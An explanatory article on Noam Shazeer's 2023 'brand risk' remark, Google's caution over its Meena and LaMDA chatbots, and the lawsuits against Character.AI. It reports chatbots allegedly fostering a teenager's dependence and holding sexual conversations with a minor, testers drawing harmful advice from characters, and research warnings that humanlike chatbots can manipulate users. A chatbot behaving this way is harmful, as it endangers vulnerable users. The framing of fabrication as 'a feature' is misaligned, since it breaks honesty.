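# Noam Shazeer's remark that large companies have "too much brand risk" to "launch anything fun"

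## What Shazeer said, and in what setting

Noam Shazeer is an American software engineer who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, the programs that power chatbots. In August 2023, while running the chatbot company Character.AI, he told an audience in San Francisco that he had left Google to start it because there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". People who want AI companies to release products quickly take the remark as a complaint that large companies are too timid. Lawyers for families who later sued Character.AI and Google take it as an admission that the founders left to avoid safety checks.

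Brand risk is the danger that a product's failures will hurt the reputation of the company that sells it. In this remark, Shazeer does not mention the separate danger to the people who use the product.

Shazeer joined Google in 2000. One of his early jobs there was improving the search engine's spelling correction, according to *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026). He left in 2021 and founded Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas, a colleague who had built a chatbot called Meena inside Google. In 2024 Google hired the founders back and licensed their company's technology in a reported $2.7 billion deal, according to *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026). Shazeer left again in June 2026 to join OpenAI.

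Character.AI offered companion chatbots, which act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Users described a real or invented person, then talked to the resulting chatbot or let others talk to it. The examples in *Your AI Friends Have Awoken*, an April 2023 episode of the podcast No Priors, were Socrates, Oprah Winfrey and a therapist bot. Wang (2023) reported in *Investing in Character.AI* that the site had 2.7 million characters after five months and that the average user spent two hours a day on it. Shazeer specified on the podcast that this average covered only people who had sent a message that day.

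### The interview

Sarah Wang, who published those figures, was also the interviewer in August. She is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had led Character.AI's funding round in March 2023, and she had joined the company's board. So when Wang asked Shazeer why he left Google, she had a stake in the answer sounding good and little reason to press him on it.

The notes to a16z's *AI Revolution* podcast give the month and city of the event. The firm called the event "exclusive" in a16z's *AI Revolution* (2023), a collection of clips that also features Mira Murati of OpenAI and David Baszucki of the games company Roblox. On 25 September 2023, the firm published a transcript of Shazeer's session as Shazeer and Wang's *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023).

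The session opened with a game in which Wang put the same questions to Shazeer and to "AI Noam", a Character.AI chatbot imitating him, whose replies Shazeer could not see in advance. A warm-up question about university drew a joke about a basketball scholarship. Wang then asked why Shazeer had left Google after almost 20 years. After Shazeer answered, Wang remarked that "that answer is also probably true", presumably because the chatbot had just given a different one. Shazeer spoke off the cuff for just under two minutes, in front of investors and fellow founders, which matters a little for how much weight to give his words.

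### The answer, in order

Shazeer began by calling language modelling "the most promising thing on earth", because a program that predicts the next word well can talk about anything. He knew many ways to improve such programs, including better architectures, better methods of spreading the work across machines, and quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. But then it struck him that "the biggest thing is just scale", and he asked whether somebody could spend a billion dollars on a model, or a trillion, instead of a million.

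Shazeer said that getting that much money takes "a massively valuable application". He named coding and dialogue as candidates, and called dialogue "the world's number one pastime".

In 2019 or 2020, De Freitas was running a chatbot as a "20% project", Google's name for work that employees choose for themselves and do in a fifth of their time. In the longer account on the April podcast, De Freitas had few staff of his own, so he recruited many helpers who were neglecting their day jobs and begged colleagues for their allotments of time on Google's AI chips. Shazeer noticed the project because its name appeared on a scoreboard of chip use. He joined, the team moved the chatbot onto much larger models, and it became an "internal viral sensation".

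"At some point we realized," Shazeer said, "there's just too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun." He immediately followed with the conclusion: "Let's do a startup, and let's maximally accelerate."

Shazeer's remark was the last step of an argument about how to pay for AI progress. He argued that better AI requires scale, that scale requires money, and that getting the money requires a product people plainly want. He thought a large company would never release the product he had. Quoted out of context, the remark sounds like a complaint about Google's culture.

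Shazeer did not address on stage the obvious objection that Google had far more money than any start-up, but he had more or less answered it in April. He told No Priors then that the biggest thing was to convince everyone that the technology was worth trillions of dollars, by demonstrating an application that was valuable to billions of people. A chatbot that only Google employees can use cannot demonstrate that, so on this account the refusal to launch a fun product also blocked funding.

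Some figures from later in the session are consistent with this. The model Character.AI was then serving had cost about $2 million in computing to train, near the bottom of the range Shazeer had just outlined. He also worked out in his head what the world's chips could soon support. Two million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 10^15 operations a second each, make 2 × 10^21 operations a second, or about 250 billion for each of eight billion people. He estimated that this was enough for a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to produce roughly a word a second for everyone on Earth. If the hardware was nearly sufficient, what was still needed was a product that billions of people wanted. He described Character.AI's goal as "an AGI company and a product-first company", where AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work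 people do. He said the right product was one that forced the company to work on the right things.

Shazeer did not specify what "maximally accelerate" referred to. He may have meant the company, the product or AI as a whole. AI as a whole seems most likely, since the answer began with wanting to "push technology forward", though in August 2023 he probably saw little difference between the three.

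Shazeer did not say what the brand risk consisted of. In April, when the podcast's hosts asked why Google, his former employer, had not released the chatbot, he said that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything", and that he "would guess" the decision came down to how much a company risks compared with how much it stands to gain. By August he was describing this as something he had "realized" rather than as a guess.

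The podcast also gives the best clue to what Shazeer meant by "fun". He argued that assistants such as Siri and Alexa present one persona to the whole world, so they must offend no one and hold no opinions, which makes them "boring". He compared their position to the Queen of England's, and recalled that the elder President Bush had annoyed broccoli farmers by saying he disliked broccoli. Character.AI avoided this problem by letting users invent as many personas as they liked. In that passage, Shazeer described the risk that a chatbot would embarrass its company by saying something that upset people, and did not mention injury to users.

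### The published text and the recording

All of this wording comes from the transcript that Andreessen Horowitz published. The firm had the same sentence on its site in May 2024, before the first of the families' lawsuits. It also released a 17-minute video. A machine transcript of the video, CEOInterviews' *Universally Accessible Intelligence with Character.ai's Noam Shazeer* (2023), differs from Andreessen Horowitz's transcript in several places.

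In the machine transcript, Shazeer says "I realized", not "we realized". This presents the thought as his own rather than a conclusion the founders shared, which matters if the sentence is used as evidence of what De Freitas believed. Just before that, in an aside missing from the published text, he says Google "forcibly renamed it [Meena] to LaMDA over some sort of social justice thing". Much later, while describing the sort of people who join Character.AI, he adds, "I was frustrated I couldn't launch at Google." The published version of that passage includes his remark about people who "love launching" things but omits the sentence about Google.

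The machine transcript certainly contains mistakes. It gives De Freitas's "20% project" as "20th project", and the podcast confirms that 20% is right. According to CEOInterviews' *Noam Shazeer*, software and human reviewers check each transcript to confirm who is speaking, but that does not mean they check every word. The podcast also confirms the renaming, but not the reason for it. Two episodes of clips from the event leave out the brand-risk remark, so they can't settle the pronoun. Still, transcription software that gets a percentage wrong does not usually invent a whole sentence about frustration, and an investor tidying a transcript would have good reason to cut a jab at Google. The two extra lines are therefore probably real, but the "I" is more doubtful, since one short word is easy to mishear or edit.

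The versions also differ over a joke. Straight after the brand-risk answer, Wang asked whether Shazeer was afraid of AGI destroying the world. Shazeer replied that the world needed a global pause of about four months, until his company had enough H100s online to train its model. An open letter that spring had called, on safety grounds, for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The allusion is clearer in the machine transcript, where Shazeer starts to say six months and corrects himself to four. Wang said, "I'll take that as a no." In the published version, Shazeer replies "No. Not yet," then talks about benefits and about working on it as the technology improves. The machine transcript has no "Not yet". The pause line is a joke about a shortage of chips, and it would be a mistake to quote it as his view on pausing AI.

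### The doctor and the friend

About four minutes after the brand-risk remark, Wang brought up how long people were spending on Character.AI. Shazeer answered that entertainment was a $2 trillion industry whose "dirty secret" was that it sold "imaginary friends that don't know you exist". He meant parasocial relationships, the one-sided attachments people form to celebrities and fictional characters. He said there were billions of lonely people and that this was "a cool first use case for AGI".

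He then explained why the company had chosen friends over other products. A medical chatbot would be slow to launch, he said, because its maker has to be "really, really, really careful about not providing false information". "But friends you ..." he said. "It's just entertainment, it makes things up. That's a feature." He wanted to move quickly because the technology was ready now, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems". There is little doubt that he made this comparison, since the clips a16z released include it in nearly the same words.

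What Shazeer said was also close to what his investors were telling founders. At the same event Martin Casado, another partner at the firm, argued that AI start-ups had struggled for decades because their products had to be correct even in rare cases, and the cost of hiring people to cover those cases consumed the profits. In the clips from a16z, Casado names companionship as one of the new markets and says that correctness now matters less. The AI friend Shazeer described fits that advice especially well because it doesn't need to be correct.

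The comparison holds up as a point about false information, since nobody minds a fictional character making things up. But a conversation can do harm without any false statements, especially to a lonely person who comes back for hours every day. Both people on stage also knew that some users were already asking the friend to do part of the doctor's job. In April Shazeer had said that many users were "lonely or troubled", that people would post that a video game character was their new therapist, and that using characters for emotional support was "just terrific". In March Wang had listed mental health among the possible uses and quoted a user whom a character had talked out of leaving high school.

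Shazeer talked about doctors and friends to explain his choice of product, and he made the brand-risk remark to explain why he left Google. Both passages show a strong preference for whatever could launch soonest, but he did not join them into one argument. His comments about doctors and friends therefore don't make the brand-risk remark a statement about safety.

Wang agreed with him and contrasted the AI friend with self-driving cars, which have to meet a different standard. In the published text, Shazeer then asks what standard anyone holds a comic book to. In the machine transcript, Wang asks this and Shazeer says, "Exactly." Either way, Shazeer accepted the comparison, which is odd because a comic book cannot reply to its reader, and he had described the attraction of Character.AI in April as being that the character could now reply.

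## The case that Google was too cautious

Shazeer explained his departure from Google months before the brand-risk remark, in a video interview posted to YouTube in January. He said only that the chatbot had "caused a bit of a stir inside of Google" and that he and De Freitas thought they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, quotes the interview.

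### The calculation

Shazeer told No Priors in April that companies weigh "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain from it". This explanation is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require anyone at Google to have been foolish or timid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching a chatbot would earn its maker $50 million but carry a 5% chance of a scandal over something it says. The scandal would cost a large company $10 billion in lost trust and business, but a start-up only $100 million, since a start-up has little reputation to damage and cannot lose more than it is worth. The expected loss, which is the chance of the scandal multiplied by its cost, would be $500 million for the large company and $5 million for the start-up.

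| Invented figures | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from launching | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chance of a scandal | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of a scandal | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Expected loss | $500 million | $5 million |
| Gain minus expected loss | −$450 million | +$45 million |

Only the start-up launches, although the chatbot is the same. On these numbers, launching makes sense for the large company only if the chance of a scandal is below 0.5%, and for the start-up if it is below 50%. The $10 billion is a plausible figure for Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising, so $10 billion was about two weeks' revenue.

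This would make Google too cautious from the public's point of view, even if it was serving its shareholders well. If a scandal drives people from Google's search engine to a rival's, Google loses a lot of money but the public loses much less. If Google withholds the chatbot to avoid that risk, everyone goes without it.

Shazeer thought that people lost a lot by going without the technology. He told No Priors that fun was "secondary" for him, and that he worked on AI because people were dying of things that technology could fix. He wanted AI to speed up medicine and other fields as soon as possible. He also doubted that a company could work out in advance what a chatbot was for. He wanted to "get something out there and let users decide", since users often knew better than developers.

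A commentary published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, similarly argued that without public experiments, people's hopes and fears about LaMDA, as De Freitas's chatbot was later named, rested at least as much on fantasy as on reality. This point seems to deserve more weight than the appeal to medicine, because it applies to a chatbot's dangers as well as its uses. But a small trial would also have supplied some knowledge of both.

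The calculation leaves out harm to users. If the launch also did $200 million worth of harm to the chatbot's users, the start-up would still expect to come out $45 million ahead, although it and its users together would come out $155 million behind. The harm affects the company's decision only if the company loses money through lawsuits or bad publicity. The table also omits whatever users gain beyond what they pay, so it can't show that launching would be wrong either. It predicts which company will launch, but a chatbot isn't safer just because a smaller company runs it.

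Shazeer did give some thought to user harm. One of the podcast's hosts said Shazeer had named safety as an obvious reason why Google didn't release LaMDA immediately. Shazeer had spoken only of products that "can say anything", but he didn't correct the host. He said that users should know the characters were fiction and should check facts elsewhere. He also mentioned filters to block pornography and anything that encourages people to hurt themselves or others. His company had 22 employees at the time, 21 of them engineers by his count.

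### What Google had built

Whether Google was too cautious depends partly on how good the chatbot was. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) introduced Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Daniel Adiwardana is De Freitas, who used another part of his surname. Shazeer appears only in the paper's acknowledgements.

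The team asked paid raters whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense after almost any remark, so it fails the second test. Averaged over the two tests, Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots. Google therefore had good reason to think it was well ahead.

Neither test measured safety, although the team used a filter to remove sensitive or toxic replies. In one conversation in the paper, a person told Meena they were depressed and asked it to cheer them up. Meena told a few jokes, then kept repeating the punchline of one about a scarecrow until the person said they had broken Meena. Adiwardana and colleagues printed the exchange as an example of repetition, and acknowledged elsewhere that their scores did not cover empathy.

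In Google's announcement of Meena on 28 January 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that because they were still working on safety and bias, "we are not currently releasing an external research demo". They added that Google might release the model itself in the coming months to help other researchers. De Freitas thus put his name to the safety explanation almost two years before he left Google. But a company blog post is better evidence of the company's position than of its author's private opinion.

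LaMDA was much larger, with up to 137 billion parameters. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described the model a few months after the founders had left Google. Shazeer was one of several dozen authors, who warned that a chatbot can score highly for quality and still be "unsafe for users". Making the model bigger improved the quality of its conversation but did little for its safety.

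Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, did improve safety. Paid workers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA and deliberately tried to provoke bad replies in some of them. Other workers marked the replies that broke safety rules, and the team trained LaMDA to predict those marks. LaMDA then generated several candidate replies to each message, discarded any with a poor predicted safety score and sent the best remaining one.

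After this training, raters found LaMDA's replies more interesting than those written by paid workers, but they were still far less safe. The comparison on interest is weak, because the workers had been given little reason to be interesting. Still, by the team's measurements, the chatbot was probably fun enough to launch before it was safe enough. Thoppilan and colleagues called their work a recipe that could "eventually" lead to versions ready for the public.

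They also wrote that people extend social expectations to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, and may respond to its apparent confidences with their own. The team's safety score could not detect slow harms, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot, because raters judged individual replies. The team warned that people who attribute a personality to such a system could be easier to deceive or manipulate. About fifteen months later, Shazeer told No Priors that "the emotional use case is huge".

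### The refusals

The most detailed account of what happened inside Google appeared in the Journal on 7 March 2023 (9to5Google, 2023). Much of it relies on unnamed current and former employees, who said De Freitas and Shazeer had pushed Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, then to build it into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo, but executives repeatedly turned them down.

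The Meena team asked Google for at least a limited release of the chatbot, like OpenAI's release of its model GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said Google's leadership refused because it did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness.

Google had announced those principles in 2018. As worded in Google's *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update*, they commit the company to avoiding "unintended results that create risks of harm" and, in appropriate cases, to testing AI "in constrained environments" and monitoring it after release. A trial with a few hundred outside researchers seems to fit that description well. It would also have reduced Google's risk at little expense. If restricting access cut the chance of a scandal in the invented example to 0.1%, the large company's expected loss would fall from $500 million to $10 million.

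Google could have learned a lot from such a trial. Thoppilan and colleagues reported that most of the people they recruited to attack LaMDA found the common problems but missed the rare ones, and the team wanted more varied testers. The charge that Google was too cautious is most convincing when applied to its decision to refuse outside researchers.

Google had better reason to be cautious with Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month for practical things such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives stopped short of a public demo, according to the Fox Business reprint. When the LaMDA team had the chatbot play Mount Everest and teach facts about the mountain, about 30% of its replies contained claims that raters could not trace to a known source. That is a serious fault in an assistant people consult for facts, even if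 it might be tolerable in a fictional friend.

In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations at the company's annual conference in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, but the public still could not use LaMDA. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on it, but did not promise to release it. They left late that year and incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in November. Pichai's request is some evidence against the later allegation that Google and the founders planned the departure together, but doesn't disprove it.

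Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 after he published conversations with LaMDA and said it was sentient. Lemoine told the Wall Street Journal that the company had considered launching a version of the chatbot that May, after Shazeer had left, but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy internally. Lemoine was not a neutral witness, but if he was right, Google abandoned that launch because of a dispute over the chatbot rather than a new finding about its safety.

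### Safety or reputation

Google's executives have given reasons similar to Shazeer's. At a staff meeting in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. Dean and Pichai also said that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products, according to Gizmodo. The risk to its reputation was greater for Google because billions of people relied on its search engine, according to BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*. All three outlets relied on CNBC's report of the meeting, so they count as one piece of evidence.

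Dean's comments are strong evidence, because safety would have been a more flattering reason to give. But he was defending Google's position in late 2022, and executives may have had other reasons in 2020. His comments also became public before Shazeer's April and August interviews, so Shazeer may have been partly repeating what he had read.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin went further in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a December 2025 talk at Stanford University. He said that Google had "for sure messed up" some eight years earlier by underinvesting in AI and not taking it seriously enough (Brin, 2025). According to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, he also said Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". That fear sounds more like concern for the brand than for users. His admission of underinvestment also supports Shazeer's complaint that nobody was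 spending enough on scale. However, Brin was speaking with hindsight about a period that began before Google had shown Meena to anyone outside the company.

The evidence for safety as a motive, mainly the 2020 announcement and Nemade's account, is older and closer to the decisions. The LaMDA team's results show that the concern had a basis. A Google spokesman also told the Journal that a research prototype was a long way from a product that people could safely use every day. He said that the company had held the chatbot back for "various reasons" over the years, which leaves room for both motives. In *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), lawyers for two Texas families allege that Google deemed Meena "too dangerous" to release. That is a much stronger claim than Nemade's, since a chatbot can fail a fairness standard without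 being dangerous.

For most of what worried Google, concern for safety and concern for reputation would have led to the same decision. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, and some Google employees feared a repeat. A chatbot that praises Hitler breaks any reasonable safety and fairness rule and also embarrasses its maker. An executive who blocked a release for fear of another Tay could truthfully have cited either reason. Shazeer was therefore probably right that reputation weighed heavily, but the safety objection wasn't necessarily a pretext.

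Protecting a company's brand is not always the same as protecting its users. A chatbot's rude opinion about broccoli threatens only the brand, but a lonely user's growing dependence on the chatbot threatens the user and may never make the news. The LaMDA team identified that danger but did not measure it, and none of the people who described Google's refusals mentioned it as a reason.

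## The case that the remark admits safety was avoided

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. On 22 October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google in federal court in Orlando. It was the first wrongful death lawsuit against an AI chatbot company, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two legal groups that represented her.

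In the complaint that opened the US civil lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), Garcia's lawyers alleged that the defendants had designed a dangerous product, marketed it to children and failed to warn parents. Shazeer's remark bears on their claim that the founders knew what they were doing. The lawyers argued that Google judged the technology too dangerous to release, and that Shazeer and De Freitas knew this and left so they could release it anyway. Allegations in a complaint have not yet been tested in court.

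### From brand risk to safety

The remark is good evidence for the last part of that argument, since Shazeer volunteered that he left to launch what a large company would not. It is much weaker evidence for the first part, because he spoke of risk to a brand and the families needed evidence of risk to users.

Brand risk can come from the risk of harming people. A chatbot that encouraged a child to self-harm would embarrass Google because people rightly think that is terrible. A company with a valuable name therefore has a selfish reason to check that its products are safe, and a founder who leaves to escape brand risk also escapes much of the pressure to check. On this view, Shazeer gave up a strong incentive to be careful so that he could move faster, and it hardly matters that he didn't mention safety.

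This seems right about incentives. But a start-up can still choose to run the checks, so leaving Google doesn't prove that the founders skipped them. Concern for the brand also wouldn't have caught every danger. Garcia's lawyers alleged that Sewell became dependent on a chatbot over many months, the kind of slow harm that Google's own tests could not detect. The lawyers also alleged sexual conversations with a minor, which any company would have wanted to prevent for its reputation alone.

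### The misquotation

Garcia's lawyers misquoted and misdated the remark. In paragraph 39 of the complaint, they wrote that "before leaving Google", Shazeer had said in an interview that he could not "do anything fun" with language models there, and that he wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology. Their footnote cites a video that a16z released in September 2023, nearly two years after he left. He said "launch", not "do", and he didn't specify what he wanted to accelerate. The lawyers also left out the reason he gave, which was "brand risk".

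The wrong date looks like carelessness, since in paragraph 74 the lawyers cited the same video for an interview that they dated differently, to 31 August 2023, and credited to another podcast, 20VC.

One paragraph before the misquotation, they had alleged in their own words, "on information and belief", that Google saw "brand safety risks" it was unwilling to take, "at least under its own name". Lawyers use "on information and belief" for things they have some reason to think true but cannot yet prove. "Brand safety" is an advertising term for keeping a company's name away from embarrassing content, but in a lawsuit about a child's death, a reader could easily take "brand safety risks" to mean dangers to the public.

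In December 2024 the same lawyers filed *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) for two Texas families. They repeated the wrong date and the wrong verb in paragraph 167. In paragraph 27 they went further, alleging that Shazeer had "acknowledged the potential dangers" of the technology in several interviews about why he left Google. His interviews of January, April and August 2023 don't support that. The closest he came was in April, when he didn't correct a host's comment about safety.

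The Verge printed the full, correct sentence in *Character ai google wrongful death lawsuit* (2024), the day after Garcia sued, and credited it to her lawyers. The complaint's account of the founders' departure does not include the sentence, so the reporter may have taken the wording from the video.

Garcia's lawyers amended the complaint twice, but the changes the legal press reported concerned other matters. The November 2024 version gave details of Google's citizenship, which the judge needed to decide whether a federal court could hear the case, according to Law360's *Mother Details Jurisdiction In Suit Alleging Character.AI Led To Son's Suicide* (2024). The July 2025 version expanded the claims about Google's help and the chatbot's design, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). Shazeer's lawyers noted in a filing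 that this second amendment left the allegations against him unchanged, and they still quoted the phrase "brand safety risks" from it. Garcia later attached that filing to her Senate evidence, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025).

The wrong date is the most damaging error. A statement made before Shazeer left Google would show what he intended at the time, and might have put Google on notice. His 2023 remark was a recollection by a founder promoting his company. The wrong verb, by contrast, hurts the families' case. "Launch" refers to what the families complained about, while "do" suggests that Google stopped Shazeer from working on chatbots, when it was paying him to work on them.

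Leaving out "brand risk" hides the weakest point in the argument. Even with all the errors corrected, the remark shows that Shazeer left partly because he expected Google never to release the chatbot. The families needed other evidence that Google held it back because users might get hurt, and that Shazeer knew this.

### What the founders knew

Some of that evidence was in the LaMDA paper, which both founders co-wrote. Garcia's lawyers quoted its warning about the social expectations people bring to humanlike chatbots.

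Russell Coleman, Kentucky's attorney general, drew a stronger conclusion from the LaMDA paper when he sued Character.AI and its founders in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2026). He argued that by February 2022 the founders had endorsed minimum safety objectives that still required further work, and that they launched Character.AI that September without finishing that work. The paper is stronger evidence of what the founders knew than the brand-risk remark, because it concerns users and predates the launch. Character.AI ran on a new model, so LaMDA's test results don't automatically apply to it, but its users were surely also prone to treat a humanlike chatbot as a person.

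Coleman quoted Shazeer's April 2023 answer about weighing risk against gain, rather than the August remark, to explain why the founders left Google. This was sensible because the question had been specifically about LaMDA, although Shazeer had introduced his answer as a guess. But Coleman also made a serious mistake about dates. He wrote that Google decided against releasing LaMDA after Blake Lemoine called it sentient in June 2022, and that the founders then left despite knowing about the concerns, when in fact they had left in 2021. They could have read about Lemoine in the news before launching Character.AI, but the affair is not evidence of what they had learned at Google.

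Garcia's lawyers also obtained a sworn declaration from Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on AI ethics until December 2020. In a 2020 paper, she and her co-authors wrote that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms", a warning that fits companion chatbots well. Gebru also swore that Google asked her to take her name off the paper and fired her after she refused. Her account is good evidence that people inside Google saw the danger, but it does little to show that the company's leaders agreed with them, and she did not claim that Shazeer had read the paper.

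### The allegation of a planned departure

Garcia's lawyers alleged, on information and belief, that Google and the founders understood that the founders would have to leave to get around Google's policies. They also alleged that Character.AI became "the vehicle" for untested technology that Google would eventually control. If so, the brand-risk remark looks much worse for Google, because Google would have had someone else take the risk under another name and collected the results later. The 2024 deal makes this more plausible, because Google did end up with the founders and a licence to their technology.

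Shazeer disputed this account in a sworn declaration in August 2025, which is also attached to Garcia's testimony. He said that Character.AI had bought most of its computing from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023, and had chosen Google's cloud service that May after considering another provider. He also said that he had not thought about returning to Google until around November 2023, and that he talked to Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI before deciding. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but contracts and emails could have shown that it was false.

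It seems unlikely that Google secretly planned from the start to take Character.AI back. Garcia's own lawyers acknowledged reports that the company had sought a partnership with other big technology companies, which would be odd if there had been such a plan. Sundar Pichai had also asked the founders to stay at Google. Shazeer didn't suggest a plan in his remark either, since he was describing an obstacle at Google and gave no hint that Google wanted him to get around it.

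### The ruling of May 2025

Character.AI and Google defended themselves on grounds that do not depend on why Shazeer left Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, a request the judge must decide as if the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' conversations as free speech, and both companies said there was no legal basis for accusing them of wrongdoing (Insurance Journal, 2025). Google's representatives had said that the company was not involved in developing Character.AI's products (Fortune, 2025).

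In an order filed on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* go ahead. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida law sets a very high bar for outrageous conduct and the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, not his mother. The claims over product defects, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment survived. Garcia dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case.

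Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*

Conway never quoted the brand-risk remark, even when she considered what Google knew. One surviving claim was that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI, which required Google to have actually known that the company was distributing a defective product. Carelessness would not be enough. Conway thought that inference could be supported by Garcia's allegations that Google's internal reports revealed defects in LaMDA and that several employees had researched the dangers to users. She compared this to a Ponzi scheme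 case in which a bank's own investigator had looked into the fraudster's accounts and found unusual activity.

Her inference also relied on Garcia's allegation that Character.AI had built its chatbot on LaMDA. Shazeer later swore that the new model used none of Google's proprietary code or data, though it built on research he had published there. If he was right, Google's reports were about a different model. Google might still have learned from them about the general dangers of such chatbots, but knowing of those dangers is further from the actual knowledge the law requires.

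The founders, who both lived in California, argued separately that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia replied that the company was their "alter ego". To prove this under Florida law, she had to show, among other things, that they had used it for an improper purpose. Conway pointed to the allegation that they had formed it to "bypass Google's safety protocols and protect Google's brand". She allowed 90 days to gather evidence on the question, after which the founders could raise their defence again. Their reasons for leaving Google were now directly relevant to whether the court could keep them in the case.

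### Shazeer's denial

When Shazeer tried again in August 2025, his lawyers wrote that "safety concerns and Google's policies simply had nothing to do with" his decision to leave. They said he had seen an opportunity to show, through an entertainment app, how popular and useful the technology could be. They added that even if he had founded a company to avoid Google's safety rules, Florida law would not count that as the kind of improper conduct Garcia needed to prove.

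The opportunity they described matches the first part of his answer to Wang, about finding an application that would pay for larger models. The denial about Google's policies is much harder to reconcile with the brand-risk remark, in which he gave large companies' reluctance to launch as a reason for leaving. He could still consistently say that safety was not a reason. The remark would have been most useful to Garcia's lawyers for challenging the breadth of his denial.

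They replied on 8 September, after questioning him under oath, and argued that he had left to escape Google's safety concerns. The public version of the reply cites other interviews, including one with The Times's technology podcast about wanting to "launch stuff", but does not quote the brand-risk remark. It also cites his sworn answers, though redactions hide many of the important ones. One sentence begins with what Shazeer recognised about Google's safety team, and the rest is redacted. The hidden testimony may be stronger evidence than his public remarks, or the lawyers may have read too much into a vague answer.

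### The Senate and the press

Garcia, a bereaved parent, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025. In her written testimony she accused the founders of "reckless disregard for the safety of children" and quoted several of Shazeer's interviews. He had told No Priors that he wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". In January 2023 he talked of letting people use the technology "however they want". A month later he said, apparently as a joke, that Character.AI was meant to "replace your mom", not Google.

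Most of these quotations support her argument better than the brand-risk remark does. "Launch as fast as we can" is plainly about speed, so readers don't have to work out what kind of risk Shazeer meant. It shows what the founders were prioritising, but it doesn't establish which precautions the company skipped.

Garcia cited the a16z session only once, for the phrase "product features". She wrote that the defendants claim sexual messages to children are such features. She was probably referring to Shazeer's line that making things up is "a feature" in an AI friend. He was talking about false statements, so the citation does not support her accusation.

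Some journalists have also read the brand-risk remark as an admission about safety. The technology news site Futurism has treated it as a complaint that Google had too much safety. This reading replaces Shazeer's "brand risk" with "safety", the word that would have supported his critics' case. It may be a fair guess about why Google was cautious, but it assumes what the families were trying to prove.

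### The settlement

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle five lawsuits, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms. Both sides in her case had been due to keep gathering evidence until May. No court decided what the remark proves.

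## What later events show about the two readings

On one reading of Shazeer's remark, Google's caution protected only its reputation, so a start-up should have been able to release a similar chatbot without much harm to users. On the other, the caution also protected users, so people who tested Character.AI should have found the kinds of danger that Google's researchers had warned about. The readings also differ over whether a large company could release such a product at all, a question Google had partly answered before Shazeer spoke.

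### What testers found

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested Character.AI and advised against its use by anyone under 18. The Kentucky Attorney General cited its April 2025 assessment when he sued the company. The testers saw some good behaviour from the characters but found that "no experience with Character.AI was exclusively beneficial", and they could repeatedly get the characters to give advice that would help someone do harm. They thought teenagers were at particular risk because teenagers act on impulse and test limits more than adults do.

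The testers drew out bad answers but did not measure how often an ordinary teenager would run into one. Still, if they could draw out bad answers repeatedly, the company's filters were not working well. Shazeer had mentioned such filters in April 2023 when discussing how to keep users safe.

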